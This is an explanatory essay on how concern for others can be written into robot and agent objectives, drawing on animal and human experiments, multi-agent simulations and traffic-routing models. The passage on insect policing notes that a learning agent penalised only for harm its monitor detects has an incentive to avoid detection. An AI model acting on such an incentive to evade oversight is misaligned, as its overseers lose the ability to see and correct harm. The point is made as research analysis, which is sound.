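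An empty ant slows from about 2.3 to 1.9 centimetres per second when it stays behind a leaf-carrier, but it can avoid some head-on encounters, which delay it by about 0.8 seconds each. The ants form alternating groups, much as cars do at a single-lane bridge. Real groups averaged 5.2 ants, compared with 4.2 in a simulation, mainly because the simulation produced too many groups of one. On a trail ten times as wide, where ants can turn aside, the leaf-carriers mostly keep to the middle.

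An ant only needs to detect a leaf, not estimate how long it will delay another ant, and the order of priority matches how useful each ant currently is to the colony's harvest. Strömbom and Dussutour note that, unlike people in traffic, the ants all work for the same colony and are so light that collisions don't damage them. The rules would suit ten delivery robots belonging to one firm better than they would suit a robot and a wheelchair user, who have no shared goal by which to rank them.

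### What will a rat pay to spare another rat?

Experiments with electric shocks come closer to measuring how much an animal will give up to avoid harming another. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, trained rats to press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, that lever also began to shock the feet of a rat in the next compartment. The other lever still gave a pellet without shocking the neighbor.

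Of 24 rats, 9 clearly switched away from the lever that shocked a neighbouring rat, cutting their use of it by between 25% and 80%. The other 15 showed no clear change, although they switched as readily as the rest when the other lever later delivered three pellets. In the control groups, one of 14 rats switched when neither lever delivered shocks, and none of 8 switched when the neighbour received shocks at times unrelated to the lever. The rats that changed were therefore responding to harm they had caused, and another rat's distress alone was not enough. Every rat in the main test had received four shocks beforehand, which makes the effect stronger.

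Further tests varied what the rats had to give up.

| Harmful lever | Harmless lever | Did rats switch? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pellet, easier to press | 1 pellet, harder to press | Yes |
| 2 pellets | 1 pellet | Yes |
| 3 pellets | 1 pellet | No |

On average, the rats would give up one pellet to spare a neighbour a shock, but not two. Individual rats differed enormously, so a robot designer who wanted to copy their behaviour would have to choose which rat to copy.

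The effect held up in a later replication by Hess and colleagues, described in *Exploring rodent prosociality*. One lever gave the rat food and shocked its neighbour, and the other did neither, so a rat had to give up the whole reward to spare its neighbour. Female rats gave more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes. The difference may have appeared because the rats had to give up more than in the earlier experiment, but the two experiments differ too much to say.

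Monkeys may go further. Masserman, Wechkin and Terris reported in 1964 that most of the rhesus monkeys in their small experiment would go hungry rather than get food by a method that shocked another monkey.

### Money for shocks

*Modeling Morality in 3-D* describes a similar choice that Molly Crockett and colleagues designed for people. A participant chooses between less money with fewer painful shocks and more money with more shocks. The participant always keeps the money, but the shocks go to the participant in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. Comparing the two kinds of trial shows how much money people want in exchange for their own pain and for a stranger's. The model that best fitted their choices had a separate weight for each.

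*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes a recent version of the experiment. The experimenters adjust the shocks to each participant's pain scale, promise that choices will stay anonymous and say that one randomly chosen trial will be carried out. Participants don't know that the "stranger" is a confederate.

People are more reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain than from their own, an effect psychologists call hyperaltruism. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* replicated the effect online with imaginary money and shocks. Participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when a stranger would be hurt, and in 37% when they would be hurt themselves. In the weighted sum, this means a stranger's pain has a caring weight above 1. Participants still took the extra money in more than half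 of the trials in which a stranger would be hurt.

People may also seem more caring when the money is imaginary. *What we say and what we do* predicted that people would expect real stakes to make others more careful about causing harm, but that an experiment would show real stakes making them less careful. *Moral Chivalry* used a task from the same line of research with 57 adults and real stakes. Each person started with £20 and decided 20 times how much of £1 to give up to protect someone else from a shock. The experimenters could multiply whatever was left by up to ten, so keeping a pound might be worth £10. An exchange rate from an online questionnaire is a doubtful guide to how people behave when that much real money is at stake.

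### Social value orientation

Psychologists more often measure concern for others with money alone, as a *social value orientation*. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the usual test, the slider measure. In each of its six choices, the participant divides points between themselves and a stranger by picking a position on a line between two extremes. The table gives the extremes as "points for me / points for the other", along with what a purely selfish person and an altruist who cares only about the other would choose.

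| Choice | From | To | Selfish person | Pure altruist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 50 / 100 |
| 4 | 50 / 100 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 15 | 50 / 100 |
| 5 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 15 | Doesn't mind | 85 / 85 |
| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 |

The score is an angle:

arctan [(average for the other − 50) / (average for me − 50)]

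A pure altruist averages 70 points for themselves and 86.7 for the other person. Subtracting 50 from each gives 20 and 36.7, which makes an angle of 61.39°. A selfish person averages 92.5 for themselves and between 44.2 and 55.8 for the other person, depending on choice 5, which puts their angle between −7.82° and 7.82°.

Murphy and colleagues place each cut-off halfway between the scores of neighbouring ideal types. People who score above 57.15° count as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive. Competitive people will give up points to stay ahead.

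Six choices are too few to convert the angle directly into a caring weight. People who add the other's points to their own at a fixed weight *w* get only six main scores.

| Caring weight *w* | Angle | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Below about −0.4 | −16.26° | Competitive |
| About −0.4 to 0 | −7.82° | Individualistic |
| 0 to about 0.4 | 7.82° | Individualistic |
| About 0.4 to 1 | 37.09° | Prosocial |
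| 1 to about 2.3 | 52.91° | Prosocial |
| Above about 2.3 | 61.39° | Altruistic |

An "individualist" may therefore have some concern for others. Like the pavement robot with a weight of 0.25, a person with a weight of 0.3 makes the same choices as a selfish person, except that they give points away when they lose nothing by it. They would score 7.82°, the most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample.

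Many people choose middle positions on the line because they want an equal split, a motive called inequity aversion. Someone who always takes the most equal option scores 37.48°, almost the same as someone who maximises the total while slightly favouring themselves. Nine optional extra choices help distinguish these two motives.

### How people score, and what the score predicts

Murphy and colleagues tested 56 people at a European university with the slider and two older measures. Averaged over all three, about 59% were prosocial, 35% individualistic and 3% competitive. Pure altruists are rare. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used a human sample in which the most common scores, to the nearest degree, were 35, 37 and 8.

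The score is fairly stable. When 46 people took the slider test again a week later, 89% stayed in the same category, and the correlation between their two angles was 0.915. Correlations were lower in other samples. *Test retest reliability of the SVO slider measure* reports a correlation of 0.79 after a week among online workers, and correlations of 0.66 or more between monthly tests of 495 Dutch participants.

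The slider test predicts behaviour only modestly. Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people take it and then play a single anonymous round of the prisoner's dilemma for real money. The correlation between a person's angle and their decision to cooperate was 0.239. Squaring that figure suggests that the angle accounts for about 6% of the variation in who cooperates. Players also have to guess what the other person will do, which the slider test is designed to leave out.

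The slider and the shock experiments also give different estimates of how much people care about others. A typical prosocial score on the slider fits a weight between 0.4 and 1 on a stranger's money, while hyperaltruism in the shock experiments implies a weight above 1 on a stranger's pain. One likely reason is that people in the slider task choose how to share a gain, while people in the shock task choose whether to hurt somebody for profit. A designer who took a single "human" caring weight from either experiment would mispredict people's choices in the other.

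### Kin, friends and strangers

In both kinds of experiment the other person is a stranger. *Influence of Self-Relevance and Reputational Concerns on Altruistic Moral Decision Making* notes that people sacrifice more for family and friends. Hamilton's rule might explain why they do so for family, but not for friends, who are usually no more related to them than strangers are. In 2017 Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed a model that covers both, in which the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare depends on their relationship. Engineers have since used the same idea in "relationship games", where each pair of agents has its own weight.

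Between unrelated individuals, something other than kinship has to make concern for others worthwhile. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe an example from coral reefs, where the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off larger fish but can cheat by eating their mucus. The larger fish avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, so a cleaner's reputation matters. They also switch to other cleaners or chase the cheat, and cleaners eat less mucus after a chase.

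People punish too, even when it costs them. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often refuse offers of less than half, and proposers often offer half. In experiments, people cooperate more when they can punish each other. A comparison of 15 small-scale societies found more cooperation in those that punished uncooperative people more.

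People punish strangers in anonymous, one-off games, which seems irrational because they will never meet again. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think the most likely explanation is that such encounters used to be rare, so people respond as they would to someone they will meet again. If so, some of the generosity in anonymous experiments is a habit people formed in situations where reputation and punishment mattered.

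### What carries over to artificial agents

Hamilton's rule doesn't apply to a robot, which has no genes to pass on. Even as an analogy it would be a poor guide, because it gives no weight to unrelated strangers, and a delivery robot's route is full of them. A robot also lacks whatever makes some rats reluctant to hurt another rat, so it has no such reluctance unless a designer builds it in. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues reduced the rats' reluctance by temporarily shutting down the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that responds both to a rat's own pain and to another's distress.

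Programmers can easily make a robot give more weight to harm to some people than to others, depending on its relationship to them. A delivery firm could have a commercial reason to make its robot favour customers over passers-by, much as people favour friends over strangers. But people may forgive favouritism towards a child or a friend more readily than favouritism towards a paying customer, so the fact that humans favour some people over others doesn't show whether robots should.

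Punishment applies to artificial agents only in part. If a robot blocks the pavement, the firm pays the fine, and a robot whose behaviour is already fixed does not change in response. During reinforcement learning, however, a penalty changes what the agent learns to do, much as killing workers' eggs reduces the benefit a worker bee gets from laying them. Policing sometimes fails in insects. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because they chemically imitate the queen's. In several species of stingless bee, females in worker-sized cells develop into miniature queens. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that polices them. A learning agent penalised only for the harm its monitor detects has a similar incentive to avoid detection.

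The slider test may not transfer to language models either. Saponara and colleagues gave it to eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the scores changed with the order of the options and the wording of the instructions. GPT-5.4 moved from selfish to prosocial when it was asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. Assigning the models a score worked better than measuring one. The researchers did this by telling the models which slider choices a person had made, then had them play a game in which two players take turns either to grab the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Models assigned more prosocial scores grabbed less often at every step, except at the last step of the version where passing would have left both players with nothing.

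## How can concern for others be written into an agent's objective?

The designer of an agent has to decide how its objective will count others' losses, because neither animals nor people provide a weight for those losses that can simply be copied. The main options are to use one weight for everybody, use a separate weight for each relationship, or limit how much harm the agent may do.

The example of the delivery robot on the narrow pavement shows how these differ. The table splits the invented delays from earlier, in seconds, among the people affected and adds an option in which the robot squeezes past slowly.

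| Option | Robot | Wheelchair user | Two walkers together | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 60 | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Squeeze past | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Pull in and wait | 120 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Go round the block | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot applies the same caring weight to everyone, it makes the same choices as in the original example. It never squeezes past, whatever the weight, because squeezing past is better than pushing through only at weights above 0.8, where waiting is better than both.

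### One weight for everybody

Hogg and Jennings tested five settings of the weight in Phoenix, a firefighting simulator. Six agents called firebosses each protect one region of a park with one, two or three bulldozers. No single fire needs more than three. When a fire breaks out, a fireboss can fight it with its own bulldozers or ask to borrow one from another fireboss. A loan saves land in the borrower's region, but the fire spreads while the bulldozer is on its way, and the lender has one fewer if a fire starts in its own region.

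To decide, a fireboss estimates how much land its own region and the others would lose under each option, and how likely the other fireboss is to agree. It then combines these estimates in a weighted sum based on the economist John Harsanyi's formula for social welfare.

| Setting | Own weight : others' weight | Caring weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 : 0 | 0 | Asks for loans, never lends |
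| Selfish tendency | 0.75 : 0.25 | 0.33 | Asks when the benefit is noticeable |
| Balanced | 0.5 : 0.5 | 1 | Asks and lends when there is a clear overall gain |
| Social tendency | 0.25 : 0.75 | 3 | Puts others' losses ahead of its own |
| Selfless | 0 : 1 | No finite value | Lends whenever it can, hardly ever asks |

Hogg and Jennings averaged 12 runs for each setting, with two to six random fires per run. When all six firebosses had the same setting, balanced agents lost the least parkland. Agents with a social tendency also did well, selfless agents did worse, and agents with either of the two selfish settings did worst. The differences shrank when every fireboss had three bulldozers.

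Agents at both extremes share too few bulldozers. Selfish agents never lend, so the time they spend asking is wasted. Selfless agents would lend, but they ask only when they have no bulldozers at all. The selfless agents still do better than the selfish ones because they spend that time fighting the fire.

Agents with a social tendency did well for the park as a whole, but individually they did very badly when bulldozers were scarce. Hogg and Jennings explain that a scarce bulldozer is so valuable that even these agents keep asking for one, while the others would lose too much by lending it. But the park's loss is the sum of the six regions' losses, so six identical agents can't all do badly while the park does well. The individual figures come from one sample fireboss, which may have had an unlucky region.

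Hogg and Jennings then made a quarter, half or three-quarters of the agents selfish. The selfless agents' results fell fastest, because they handed over bulldozers on request and got none back. Balanced agents' results fell less, because they refused loans that would set them back too much. Adding a few selfish agents to a selfless society improved its results, because they asked for spare bulldozers that the selfless agents had not been requesting. With more selfish agents, the park's losses rose again.

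### Changing the weight as conditions change

A fixed weight can be wrong for the current conditions, so Hogg and Jennings added a controller that resets the weights according to the number of bulldozers, the wind and the seriousness of the fire. It also picks which other firebosses to consider. Agents with this controller lost less land than selfish or balanced agents, almost 50% less in some settings. The new weights don't account for all of the improvement, because an agent that considers fewer colleagues also decides faster.

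Agents that learned from past replies whom to ask did even better. A single learning agent among selfish ones gained little because it had nobody to borrow from.

*Socially-Aware Multiagent Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler rule for two players. An agent gives more weight to the other player when it earns more than that player, and less when it earns less. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate if both started with a high enough weight, but an agent that faced a selfish opponent became selfish too. Over 100 random games, with payoffs from 1 to 4 for each player, pairs using the rule earned an average combined payoff of 7.24 points, compared with about 6.5 for two earlier methods.

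The rule responds to earnings, though, and a player can earn less without being exploited. In some coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices but one gains more, the better-off player ends up with the maximum weight and the worse-off player with none.

### Trading income against a good record

*Socially Conscious Decision-Making* (Glass and Grosz, 2003) gives agents a reason to be reliable without requiring them to estimate what others lose. In its simulation, 12 agents maintain a computer network together for 52 weeks. Each week, 250 to 350 outside offers arrive, which pay more on average than the group's tasks, and an agent that accepts one must abandon a group task it was due to do. The whole group shares the cost of the default, and that cost is higher if no colleague is free to take over. The defaulting agent also drops in a ranking that determines who gets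 the most valuable tasks later, so even an agent that considers only income has some reason to keep its group task.

On top of this, each agent keeps a private tally of "brownie points". The tally doesn't affect its pay or its place in the ranking. The changes are

- for keeping the task: + (value of offer ÷ value of task)
- for defaulting: − (value of task)² ÷ value of offer

If the task is worth 40 and the offer 80, the agent's tally rises by 2 points if it keeps the task and falls by 20 if it takes the offer. The agent puts its expected income and its tally on a common scale and chooses by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the tally runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't a caring weight, because it multiplies the agent's own record rather than anyone else's loss.

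Glass and Grosz averaged 30 runs for each setting. As the weight on the tally rose, agents defaulted less and the group earned more from its own tasks. Total income, which includes income from outside offers, peaked at a weight of about 0.3, although nearby weights yielded about as much. At higher weights, agents turned down offers that would have more than covered the cost of defaulting.

This peak appeared only when the group had ten tasks to do at once, the busiest schedule Glass and Grosz tested. With fewer tasks, total income was much the same across a wide range of weights and seemed to be highest at a weight of zero. They advise against zero anyway, because agents then default most often and the group earns least from its own work. That is reasonable for a maintenance team that needs its network to work, but the justification is the value of reliability rather than total income.

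The tally also measures harm to others only roughly. An agent loses the same number of points whether or not a colleague can take over, although the group loses much less if one can. To make the agent respond to the harm itself, a designer would have to include the group's loss in the formula.

Agents that knew when the group would disband defaulted nearly three times as often in the last week as agents that didn't know. In mixed groups, less responsible agents earned slightly more than their responsible colleagues, because they kept their outside earnings but shared the cost of defaulting with the group. However, a group of only irresponsible agents did worse than a group of only responsible ones.

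### A weight for each relationship

The formula that Hogg and Jennings used allows a different weight for each acquaintance, but their experiments gave them all the same weight. Separate weights can change what an agent does. Suppose a delivery firm gives its customers a weight of 1 and passers-by a weight of 0.25. If the wheelchair user is a customer and the walkers aren't, pushing through scores 60 + 90 + 15 = 165 and waiting scores 120 + 10 + 5 = 135, so the robot waits. If she isn't a customer, she and the walkers all have a weight of 0.25 and the robot pushes past her, as in the original example.

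The caring coefficients of Alamdari and colleagues, which made an agent build a fence for Alice, also differ from person to person, and someone has to choose each one. Chen and colleagues instead use what they call a relationship game to search for the weights that produce the lowest social cost.

The game represents each kind of relationship as a square table, or matrix, with a row and a column for every agent. An entry of 1 in row *i* and column *j* means that agent *i* has that relationship to agent *j*, and 0 means that it doesn't. Every matrix has one weight. Multiplying each matrix by its weight and adding the matrices together gives a single table *W*, and agent *i* then minimises

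modified cost of *i* = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ × (actual cost of *j*)

where the sum runs over all agents, including *i*. For the three cars on the two-lane road, one matrix links each car to itself and another links it to the other two. If the first has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.6, each car multiplies its own delay by 0.8 and the others' delays by 0.6. That is the same as a caring weight of 0.75.

The cars also make mistakes. Each one picks a lane with a probability proportional to

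exp(−expected modified cost ÷ λ)

so cheaper lanes are likelier but never certain. A larger λ makes the choice more random. When every car's probabilities fit the probabilities of all the others, the cars are in a *quantal response equilibrium*, a version of the ordinary equilibrium for agents that sometimes err.

A program starts with random weights. It calculates an equilibrium, changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the social cost, and repeats these two steps up to 2,000 times. After each change, it rescales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. Without the rescaling, it could multiply every weight by ten, which would have the same effect as dividing λ by ten, and the cars would make fewer mistakes only because the weights were bigger.

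The same weights can lead to several equilibria, so Chen and colleagues wrote two versions of the search. One lowers the social cost of the best equilibrium, and the other lowers that of the worst, which is used to calculate the price of anarchy. The second version is safer if nobody knows which equilibrium the cars will reach, but it searches for the worst equilibrium by restarting from random points and sometimes misses it.

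### Why concern helps the three cars

In the three-car case, selfish cars that never make mistakes already reach the lowest total delay, so the weights can reduce delay only when the cars' choices are partly random.

If the car in *b* moves to *a* while the other two stay there, the total rises from 6 minutes to 9, but a selfish car counts only its own extra delay of 1 minute. With λ at 0.5, it makes the move about 12% of the time. If it gives equal weight to all three cars, the rescaled weights are about 0.71 each, and the weighted extra delay is about 2.1. It then makes the move about 1.4% of the time. Staying in *b* is the better choice either way, but concern for the others makes the mistake of moving rarer.

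This benefit depends on λ, which describes how the agents err. In this situation, a human driver might benefit from these weights, but a program that always takes the lowest-cost option would not.

### Why the ambulance makes the cars hinder one another

In the second case, an ambulance joins the three cars, and the social cost counts its delay eight times. There are now four weights: one for a vehicle's own delay, one that ordinary cars give to each other's delays, one that they give to the ambulance's delay, and one that the ambulance gives to theirs.

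In the run that Chen and colleagues illustrate, the search for the best equilibrium began with equal weights and gradually raised the weight that ordinary cars gave to the ambulance. It also lowered the weight they gave to each other below zero, so that each car counted the others' delays as a benefit. Chen and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but the delays in different arrangements suggest a reason for it.

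| Lane *a* | Lane *b* | Weighted social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | Ambulance | 3 × 3 + 8 × 2 = 25 |
| Ambulance | Three cars | 8 × 1 + 3 × 6 = 26 |
| Ambulance and two cars | One car | 8 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 32 |
| Two cars | Ambulance and one car | 2 × 2 + 8 × 4 + 4 = 40 |

The best arrangement overall puts the ambulance alone in the slower lane and all three cars in the other. If one car joins the ambulance, the ambulance loses 2 more minutes and that car loses 1 more, but the other two cars save a minute each. Concern for those two cars therefore gives the car a reason to move into the ambulance's lane, while a negative weight on their delays gives it a reason to stay where it is and keep that lane clear.

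So the weights found by such a search don't show whose time matters. The social cost still counts an ordinary driver's minute as a minute, even though the cars are set to delay each other. Anyone who saw only the cars' objectives would think they were designed to be spiteful.

Such weights can also do harm outside the situation that produced them. Suppose the ambulance has left, two of the cars are in *a* and the third is in *b*. If the third car gives the others a weight below −0.5, it will move to *a*, because it loses 1 minute and delays them by 2 minutes in total. The social cost then rises from 6 minutes to 9. A designer could avoid this by using negative weights only when an ambulance is present, or by ruling them out altogether, though that might delay the ambulance.

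### Limits and rankings

A designer may be able to set a limit on how long an agent can delay strangers, even without knowing how much a minute of their time is worth. With a *cap*, the agent takes the best option for its task that keeps the burden on others within a limit. With a *ranking*, the agent finds the best options for the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. Designers usually allow some *slack*, so that options slightly worse than the best on the first objective are still considered.

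Applied to the same pavement, these rules give quite different results.

| Rule | Robot's choice |
|---|---|
| Caring weight of 1 for everybody | Wait |
| Weight of 1 for customers and 0.25 for passers-by, nobody a customer | Push through |
| Others' delay capped at 110 seconds | Squeeze past |
| Others' delay capped at 60 seconds | Wait |
| Delivery first with 20% slack, then least delay to others | Push through |
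| Delivery first with 100% slack, then least delay to others | Wait |
| Least delay to others first with no slack, then delivery | Go round the block |

A cap of 110 seconds makes the robot squeeze past, the one choice that no single weight can produce. Squeezing past has a higher social cost than waiting, 200 seconds in total compared with 150, but once the robot is within its limit, it has no reason to reduce the delay any further.

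A weight and a cap can also lead to the same choice on one street and different choices on another. In the original example, the robot waited under both a weight of 1 and a cap of 60 seconds. The table shows two variations of that street, with the robot's delay before the slash and everyone else's after it.

| Street | Options | Weight of 1 | Cap of 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driveway right beside the robot | Push through 60 / 50, wait 65 / 0 | Wait | Push through |
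| No driveway and a long way round | Push through 60 / 90, go round 600 / 0 | Push through | Go round |

On the first street, the capped robot delays other people by 50 seconds to save itself 5. On the second, it takes an extra 540 seconds to spare them 90. The weight does better on both streets when only a little time is at stake. But with a finite weight, a large enough saving can justify an injury, which a cap of zero injuries rules out. Caps therefore suit harms that should not happen at all, and weights suit small losses that people can reasonably trade.

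The usual argument for ranking objectives instead of weighting them is that a ranking needs less justification. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives an example from machine learning. Most people agree that a model's accuracy matters more than its size, but it is hard to defend weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33. The paper notes that a ranking still needs a tolerance threshold, and that some objectives have no natural order. A delivery firm would find a tolerance of 20% as hard to defend as a weight of 0.2.

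Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a design in which the agent puts its task first and reducing side effects second. The agent may give up some task performance to reduce side effects, up to a limit called the slack. They say that this design is unsuitable for safety-critical harms because the task still comes first. If every option within the slack would injure somebody, the agent takes one of them, so the order of the objectives matters more than the slack when the harm is serious. Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that the size of the trade-off should depend on how much harm users will tolerate, which is hard to judge when the task and the harm are in different units.

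A cap has the opposite problem, because sometimes no option meets it. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a driverless car with puddles on every route. If the cap on splashing pedestrians is zero, the car can't set off, and its designer needs a second rule for that case. Slack avoids this problem because the best available option always falls within it.

### Learning to stay within a limit

An agent that learns by trial and error can turn a limit back into a weight. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes algorithms that first improve the top-ranked objective, then improve the next one as long as the first gets no worse. They enforce this condition with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that rises while the agent is breaking the condition and falls when it has room to spare. If the designer sets a cap on harm, the multiplier acts as the weight the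 agent gives to others' interests, and the algorithm finds its value.

The result depends on whether the limit applies to every encounter or to the average. If the pavement robot may delay others by 110 seconds on average, it can push through on two trips out of three and wait on the third. Others then lose an average of 110 seconds and the robot loses 80, less than the 100 it loses by squeezing past every time. The multiplier would settle at 0.5, where pushing through and waiting score the same. People still lose 150 seconds when the robot pushes through, so a designer who wants to protect each person needs a limit on each encounter.

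A limit on a whole day's delays creates another difficulty, because the right action depends on how much of the allowance the robot has already used. The robot may be allowed to push past people at a corner in the morning but have to wait for the same people there in the afternoon. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the present state contains everything relevant. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a common learning method performs very poorly in most cases when it uses thresholds, because the values it tries to learn don't satisfy this assumption. One remedy is to include the remaining allowance in the state, but the agent then has more to learn.

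### Combining fixed limits with a social awareness index

Some recent designs use limits for safety and leave only the smaller question of who gives way to a weight. Upadhyay, Das and Jagtap (2026), in *Incorporating Social Awareness into Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems*, give each robot a "social awareness index" between 0 and 1. Every robot must avoid collisions and reach its target by a deadline, whatever its index. When two robots come close, the index determines how much of the effort of avoiding each other falls to each:

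share of robot *k* = index of *k* ÷ (index of *k* + index of *l*)

A robot with an index of 0.7 that meets one with 0.3 takes 70% of the effort. Two robots with the same index split the effort equally, whether both have 0.1 or both have 0.9. Multiplying every robot's index by the same number therefore changes nothing, whereas raising every agent's caring weight can change what a group does.

The controller surrounds each robot with a moving bubble that the robot must stay inside. As two robots approach each other, their bubbles shrink and steer apart, and the robot with the larger share changes its path more. Upadhyay and colleagues prove that the bubbles never overlap and that each one arrives on time if the starting points and targets are far enough apart. The deadline also limits how much a considerate robot can lose by giving way.

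In a test of the design, two real robots had to swap places within 120 seconds while avoiding moving obstacles. The robot with an index of 0.7 gave way more than the one with 0.3, and exchanging the indices reversed the behaviour. In a simulated passage wide enough for only one robot, two robots using an older safety method both drove up to it and got stuck. When they used this design instead, the robot with an index of 0.9 took a detour and the one with 0.1 went straight through.

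The difference between the robots' indices probably matters more in that passage than how large the indices are, because one robot has to go first. A coin toss might also have worked, but it could have delayed the robot with the urgent delivery.

In 25 random trials each with 5, 10 and 20 ground robots, the new method had no collisions, even with disturbances that caused collisions under two other socially aware methods. With 20 robots, it took 0.86 milliseconds per step, compared with 2.09 and 352 for the other two. But the guarantee doesn't account for limits on motor power, so a robot that can't accelerate hard enough may leave its bubble.

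The indices are also fixed in advance. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying groceries should have a higher index than one carrying urgent medicine, but they leave finding the best values to future work. A firm that could choose its own robots' indices would have a reason to set them low, so that its rivals' robots would steer around them.

The index also doesn't cover anyone outside the system. The controller treats everything that isn't one of its robots as an obstacle, and it doesn't use the index to avoid obstacles. A robot with an index of 0.99 would avoid hitting the wheelchair user, but its objective would not include the time she spent waiting for it to move.

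## Does more concern for others always lower the total cost?

More concern for others can raise the total cost, even when no agent's caring weight is above 1. When a single robot chose alone and knew the costs, a weight of 1 always gave the lowest social cost. But on a road network, thousands of drivers respond to one another, and an altruistic car may make room for a driver who gains nothing from it.

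### Two roads between the same towns

Suppose many drivers travel from one town to another. The main road always takes 1 hour. The short cut takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers uses it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do and an hour if they all do. No single car noticeably changes the travel times.

Selfish drivers all take the short cut because it never takes longer than the main road. This fills it up, so everyone spends an hour driving and the short cut saves nobody any time.

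A driver who joins the short cut spends *x* hours on it and also slows down everyone else there. The delay to each of them is tiny, but it adds up to another *x* hours. The amount that one more driver adds to everyone's total travel time is the *marginal cost*:

marginal cost = *t*(*x*) + *x* × *t*′(*x*)

Here *t*(*x*) is the travel time and *t*′(*x*) is the rate at which it rises with traffic. On the short cut, *t*(*x*) + *x* *t*′(*x*) equals 2*x*. A driver with a caring weight of *w* multiplies the second term by *w*, so drivers keep joining the short cut until *x* + *wx* equals the one hour that the main road takes, which happens at *x* = 1/(1 + *w*).

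| Caring weight *w* | Share on the short cut | Time on the short cut | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 60 minutes | 1 hour |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 40 minutes | 7/9 hour |
| 1 | 1/2 | 30 minutes | 3/4 hour |
| 2 | 1/3 | 20 minutes | 7/9 hour |

The price of anarchy for selfish drivers is therefore 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. No network has a higher price of anarchy if its travel times rise linearly with traffic.

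A toll can have the same effect as concern for others. If every driver on the short cut pays a charge equal to *x* × *t*′(*x*), selfish drivers also split evenly, because the short cut then takes them 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30 minutes to them. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, note that this charge, called a Pigouvian toll, gives the lowest social cost when everyone responds to it. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, adds the condition that all drivers value their time equally. Drivers who ignore the toll are like selfish drivers among altruists, so his results on partial altruism also apply to tolls.

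The last row of the table shows that a weight of 2 does no better than a weight of 0.5. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, found a more extreme case in a simulated city with 1,000 drivers and two routes. They let human drivers settle into a routine, then replaced some of them with a centrally controlled fleet. A fleet that minimised everyone's travel time achieved the lowest possible average travel time once it was large enough. A fleet that minimised only the human drivers' time sent nearly all its cars down the slower route, and when it made up most of the traffic, average travel time was far above that minimum. Even a selfish fleet helped everyone once it made up more than about a quarter of the traffic, presumably because many of the cars it would otherwise have delayed were its own.

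Drivers bear unequal shares of the cost when the total is lowest. On the two roads, half the drivers spend twice as long travelling as the other half. Jamróz and colleagues also found that travel times became more unequal as their fleet approached the optimum.

Now suppose that only 10% of the drivers on the two roads are altruistic, in the traffic researchers' sense of minimising social cost. They use the main road and still need an hour, while the other 90% get through the short cut in 54 minutes. Each additional altruist lowers the total travel time until half the drivers are altruistic, after which more make no difference. Brown cites earlier proofs that altruists never raise the total on side-by-side roads like these, as long as everyone can use all of them.

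### How a sacrifice can help nobody

The result changes if some cars may not use some roads. Suppose 2,000 cars, half of them driverless, can choose from three roads:

| Road | Travel time | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow road | 1 hour 59 minutes | Everyone |
| Middle road | 1 hour for every 1,000 cars on it | Everyone |
| Reserved road | 1 hour | Human drivers only |

If all the cars are selfish, the driverless cars take the middle road and the human drivers take the reserved road. Everyone spends an hour travelling, which makes 2,000 hours in total.

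If the driverless cars become altruistic, each one counts the delay it causes others as well as its own travel time. A car on the middle road spends an hour there and delays the others by a total of another hour, so its marginal cost is 2 hours. The marginal cost of the slow road is a minute lower, so the driverless cars switch to it. As they leave, the middle road speeds up and human drivers move over from the reserved road until the middle road takes an hour again. The human drivers' trips are no shorter than before, but each driverless car now spends almost an extra hour on the road. Total travel time is 2,983 hours, nearly 50% more than before.

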